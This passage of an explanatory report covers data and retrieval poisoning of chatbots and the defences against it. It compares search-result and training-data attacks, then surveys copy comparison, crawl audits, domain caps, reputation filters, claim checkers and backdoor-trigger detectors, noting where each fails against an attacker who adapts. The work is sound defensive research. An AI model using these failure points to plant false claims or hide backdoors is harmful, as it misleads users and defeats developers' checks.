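An attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim may be able to do it through web search, without poisoning the training data. A page can appear in the chatbot's search results within days. It doesn't have to pass through a curation pipeline, and its effect isn't diluted by trillions of training tokens. The attacker can also check immediately whether the page worked by asking the chatbot a question.

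Websites are also more open to retrieval. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that only 6.0 to 6.5 percent of the top million sites blocked Perplexity's crawler or the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic use to fetch pages for users. This openness can also hurt an attacker, because it gives the chatbot more reliable pages to choose from.

The main argument against retrieval as the easier route is that a search system has to choose the attacker's page for each question, and it will usually find better sources on a well-covered subject. ISD found that popular chatbots rarely cited the Pravda network despite its millions of articles. Yesilyurt expected Google to remove most of the 60,000 pages from its index within months. A company can also block a site's domain to stop a chatbot from retrieving it, as DFRLab points out, but it has no equally quick fix for a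 claim that a model has already learned.

The permanence of poisoned training data is less of an advantage if the effect is small. The planted preferences in the study by Graf and colleagues mostly faded in post-training, and no one has shown that a farm's claim survived into a finished chatbot. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim on a subject that few reliable pages cover can probably do it more cheaply by targeting retrieval. Backdoors are different because a model has to learn them in training, and an attacker may accept a long wait and poor odds for a behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

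## How could developers detect altered copies or limit the harm?

Developers can usually check an altered mirror against its original, which they cannot do with new text on a content farm. They could align the two versions and keep the publisher's wording wherever they differ. None of the curation pipelines described so far does this for web pages, but researchers have already built most of the components needed.

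### Comparing copies with originals

Deduplication software already finds most lightly altered copies when it sorts near-copies into groups. It then keeps one document from each group and deletes the others without recording how they differ. A developer could have the software compare the documents in each group before deleting any.

*A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications* (Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a comparison, called text alignment, works. The software cuts both documents into short overlapping word sequences, marks those that occur in both, and joins neighbouring matches into longer passages. If a mirror inserted a 60-word paragraph halfway through a 3,000-word paper, alignment would produce two matching passages of about 1,500 words each, separated by 60 words found only in the mirror. A swapped name would appear as a gap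 of a word or two in both versions.

The developer then needs a rule for choosing a version. For a journal article, the developer could keep the text from the publisher's site or a preprint server. For a news story, the earliest capture in Common Crawl is a reasonable guess at the original, though the crawler may have reached a mirror first.

In *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018) came closest to searching for altered copies on the scale of the web. They compared all 4.2 million articles in English Wikipedia with 591 million pages from Common Crawl and found 1.6 million reused passages on 4,898 sites. On nearly all the pages, copied text made up more than 90 percent of the main content. About 94 percent of the pages never mentioned Wikipedia, so a developer could not have found the original by looking for a credit. The team had two months of computing time on 130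 machines. Comparing only documents that deduplication has already grouped should take far less computing time, because it rules out almost all pairs. But they were looking for shared text, not alterations, and did not use the results to filter training data.

Code is easier to compare because programmers usually keep a full history of their changes. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) matched nearly 583 million files from The Stack v2, a code corpus, with the histories of almost all public software projects. About 17 percent of the files had a newer version, and about 17 percent of those had received a bug fix, judging by the programmers' notes. Even the most heavily deduplicated edition contained 19,944 files with known security holes that somebody had since fixed.

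Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with newer versions. That would remove many accidental errors, but their system counts a change made in any project as an update, so it could accept a malicious edit from a cloned project. To prevent this, a developer would have to accept updates only from the original project, which is often hard to identify. For 67 percent of the files that occurred in several projects, The Stack v2 credited a project other than the one with the earliest recorded copy.

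### Where the comparison fails

If the publisher blocks crawlers and no older snapshot contains the original, the software can only compare the mirrors with one another, which shows that somebody changed the text but not who did. A majority vote would fail if nine mirrors carried the same alteration and only one matched the original.

Publishers also revise their own work. After MDPI corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in one of its papers, copies of the uncorrected paper no longer matched the publisher's version. A developer who always kept the oldest text would keep the error, but choosing the newest would favour recent mirrors. The safest choice is probably the publisher's latest version, if the developer can tell who the publisher is.

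Two texts can look like altered copies of each other and both be correct. Wikipedia has thousands of short articles on Polish villages that differ only in names, distances and directions. Alshomary and colleagues found 110 million reused passages within Wikipedia and estimated that at least 87 percent were of this kind. In a sample of 100 pairs that their software labelled as real copying rather than shared templates, only 57 were. This is a serious problem for detecting altered copies by comparing texts, because an attacker's change to a name or number looks just like the difference between two village articles.

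Gienapp and colleagues found 91 million reused passages in 4.2 million open-access papers, but they first removed numbers, tables and citations, which cause many false matches. Their comparison would therefore miss a changed dose or a planted citation, although a second comparison of the full passages could reveal either. They also insist that software should not decide which of two texts is plagiarised.

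Rewording makes alignment much less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the software used by Alshomary and colleagues scored 0.84 on plain copies but 0.64 on a test set that included disguised ones. Gienapp and colleagues' method found only about a tenth of the reused passages when the copier had summarised them. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of how news agencies reuse reports, aligns individual sentences by similarity because comparing whole documents did not detect paraphrases well enough. Matching translations would require software that compares meanings, and such software could easily miss a changed name.

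A developer who cannot identify the original could delete only the passages on which the copies disagree. This would remove little text, but an attacker could exploit it by publishing copies with a true statement changed. The pipeline would then delete that statement from the original too.

### Lists, audits and direct feeds

Comparison does not help against farms that publish new text, so developers need information about those sites. DFRLab recommends auditing public crawls before training, as it did when it searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network. Anyone can query the archive's index, and every developer who uses the archive can use the results of one audit. DFRLab expects open-weight projects and small companies to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to check it rigorously. Such an audit finds only addresses that somebody already suspects.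 The cheap language-model search that found the Slovak content farm did not require a list of suspected addresses, so developers could combine the two methods.

Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting the addresses of poisoning services that people disclose on forums such as Reddit. Developers could use an address to identify Poison Fountain's text even though the text keeps changing. But a list built from Reddit posts would have caught only about 11 percent of the trap and Poison Fountain documents that the team found in Common Crawl, because no Reddit user had disclosed the two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Most of the documents it would have missed probably contained no article text.

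Developers can also get articles directly from journals and code from the sites that host it. A direct feed from a publisher avoids altered copies and can deliver corrections. The originals can still be unreliable, since the feed would include paper-mill papers published in a society's official proceedings. Mirrors would also remain in the web part of the corpus unless the developer used the feed to find and remove them. Feeds from code hosts offer less protection because the hosts store clones alongside originals.

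When a dataset is distributed as links, checking each file against its original hash stops the buyer of an expired domain from swapping the content, but it also rejects files that changed for ordinary reasons. Five years after one collection of 3.3 million pictures was first downloaded, researchers studying expired image domains found that about 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. They found no sign of poisoning, so rejecting every mismatch would have discarded 1.8 million apparently harmless pictures. A hash also cannot show whether the content was accurate when the dataset's makers first downloaded it.

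### Reputation, caps and changes over time

Graf and colleagues propose three measures against planted comments, none of which they tested. Developers could separate comments from the main text, give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare captures of the same page and treat newly added comments as risky. Removing comments would not protect against mirrors, whose owners control the main text. It could also remove useful answers if the software mistook forum posts for comments.

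Comparing captures over time is more relevant because it could detect changes that a new owner made to a reliable site. It cannot detect an alteration that a mirror already contained when the crawler first visited, and it cannot be used on the many addresses in each snapshot that have no earlier capture.

Capping the number of pages from each domain would reduce the influence of large farms, but the effect depends on how the developer counts domains. The Slovak farm used only two hosting domains, so a cap of 1,000 documents per hosting domain would have left at most 2,000 of its 1.4 million documents. A cap of 1,000 per subdomain might have removed few, because the farm's subdomains averaged only 494 documents. The cap per hosting domain would also have removed pages from legitimate sites on the same free hosts. Neither cap would reliably stop an attacker who needs only 250 documents.

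A developer could instead score each site's reputation by its age, its links or the judgement of professional raters. Excluding low-scoring sites might remove many content farms, but nobody has measured how much poisoning this would prevent in a full pipeline.

### What reputation filters cost

Small sites would lose the most if developers used reputation to decide what enters a corpus. Poorly linked sites supply most of Common Crawl's substantial pages, and excluding them would also remove facts that larger sites do not cover.

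Smaller languages have fewer established publishers and fewer people who rate them. NewsGuard's list of AI content farms, for instance, covers 16 languages. A score based on a site's age and links could also favour state media, which already supply a large share of the pages in languages such as Uyghur. Training data in smaller languages is probably also easier to poison, so their speakers need more protection, but a crude filter could remove more of their text.

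Reputation scores trained on mainstream publications might also penalize experimental fiction, personal notes and writing in dialect, much as rules about form already penalize technical documentation.

Developers could avoid much of this damage by using reputation only to choose between matching copies. A journal's version would then replace a mirror's, and a small site's original text would stay in the corpus. The method would not remove content farms that publish original text, which need a different defence.

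### Checking claims against a reference

In medicine, software can check individual claims against reference works. Alber and colleagues, who studied poisoned medical models, built a checker around a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content produced by poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. The checker runs in near real time on ordinary consumer hardware, and developers can use it with any model.

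It checks a model's answers, however, and not the training data. Poison is much rarer in a corpus than harmful answers are in the output of a poisoned model, so false alarms would matter more. If a share *q* of passages are poisoned, and the checker flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the good ones, the fraction of flagged passages that are really poisoned is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sq}{sq + f(1-q)}$$

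If 0.001 percent of passages are poisoned, and the checker catches 91.9 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, only about one flagged passage in 1,100 would be poisoned. A developer might accept losing 1 percent of the text, but the losses could include new findings that the checker's reference does not yet contain.

Few other subjects have such a reference, and language models were a poor substitute when Zhang and colleagues used them to check Poison Fountain's output. Some poison contains no false claim to check. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that poisoning less than 0.005 percent of a model's training data taught it a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in that data. Comparing copies could still reveal such poison if someone had inserted it into a known document.

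Most of these measures work better against people who are not trying to evade them:

| Measure | Accidental contamination | An attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing copies | Good for small changes | Weak against rewording and new text |
| Audits and address lists | Good for known sites | Weak against new domains |
| Caps per domain | Good for large farms | Weak against many small sites |
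| Comparing snapshots | Good for sites with a history | Weak against new sites |
| Direct feeds alone | Good, but not for errors in the originals | Strong, unless the attacker can publish in the source |
| Checking claims | Good where a reference exists | Weak outside the reference |

These judgements are mostly inferences, because researchers have not tested the measures against an attacker who knows about them. Direct feeds are the strongest measure because an attacker cannot get into them by publishing another website, but a corpus built only from feeds would be far smaller than one built from the web. Using several of the other measures together would at least make an attack harder.

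### Finding poison after training

Data attribution tries to trace a model's answer back to the training documents behind it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, then ranked the documents most likely to support each answer. The candidates included decoys that covered the same subject but lacked the facts needed for the answer, which made the task similar to telling an altered copy from its original. Their method placed the right document in the top ten 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the best search method. An investigator checking the top ten would therefore miss the source almost half the time, even when searching a collection much smaller than the web.

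*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost perfect results on an easier task. The researchers poisoned 5 percent of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then used a prompt that set off the backdoor to find the poisoned ones. A developer who did not know the trigger would have no such prompt, and would have to search the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus.

Other tools look for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that feeds a model the special markers used to format conversations, which can make it reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments, looking for ones that dominate the model's processing of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier. Microsoft reports good results with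 few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best if the backdoor always produces the same response.

Triggers that consist of a topic are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

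In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. Testing candidate triggers one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates, which is help a real investigator would not have. A three-token trigger drawn from the same number of candidates would have about 14 trillion possible combinations. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

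Investigators without access to the weights can try feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, found backdoors in five of six models this way, and 92 percent of their detections were correct. A single starting prompt succeeded only 19.2 percent of the time. If 20 prompts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

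$$1-(1-0.192)^{20} \approx 0.99$$

The failure on the sixth model shows that they are not fully independent, since some models resist every prompt.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that reads part of the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker changed the training procedure to hide the trigger, the method failed on all 16 attempts. The owner of a content farm does not control the training procedure, so that failure matters less here than for a model downloaded from a stranger.

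These detection studies mostly planted backdoors through fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues, for example, used poison rates of 1 to 10 percent, thousands of times the rate for 250 poisoned documents in the largest pretraining experiment. The detectors may therefore do worse on backdoors learned from the web.

The larger problem with altered copies is that most would plant a claim without any trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) notes that most detectors assume an explicit, narrow trigger and do not generalise to misinformation. A developer could instead ask the model about claims that an audit had found in the training data and compare its answers with a reliable source. This can show whether the model repeats known claims, but a false date for a village fire, for example, would go unnoticed unless somebody thought to ask about it.

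### What laboratories disclose

Developers of open models publish much of how they screen their data. The report on Olmo 3 describes its filters in detail, and TildeOpen's developers have explained which kinds of site and subject they removed. Much less is public about the largest commercial corpora. Zhang and colleagues point out that AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or store, so outsiders cannot audit those collections as DFRLab audited Common Crawl. DFRLab notes that Meta deduplicates, filters and scores its data before training, but these general descriptions do not show whether Meta compares copies with their originals.

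Graf and colleagues warn that disclosure also helps attackers, who can run an open developer's filters on their own text before publishing it. A company can avoid this by keeping its filters private, but then nobody outside can check whether they work. Companies could reduce this conflict by letting independent auditors test their pipelines with harmless altered copies, then publishing only the share of copies that survived.
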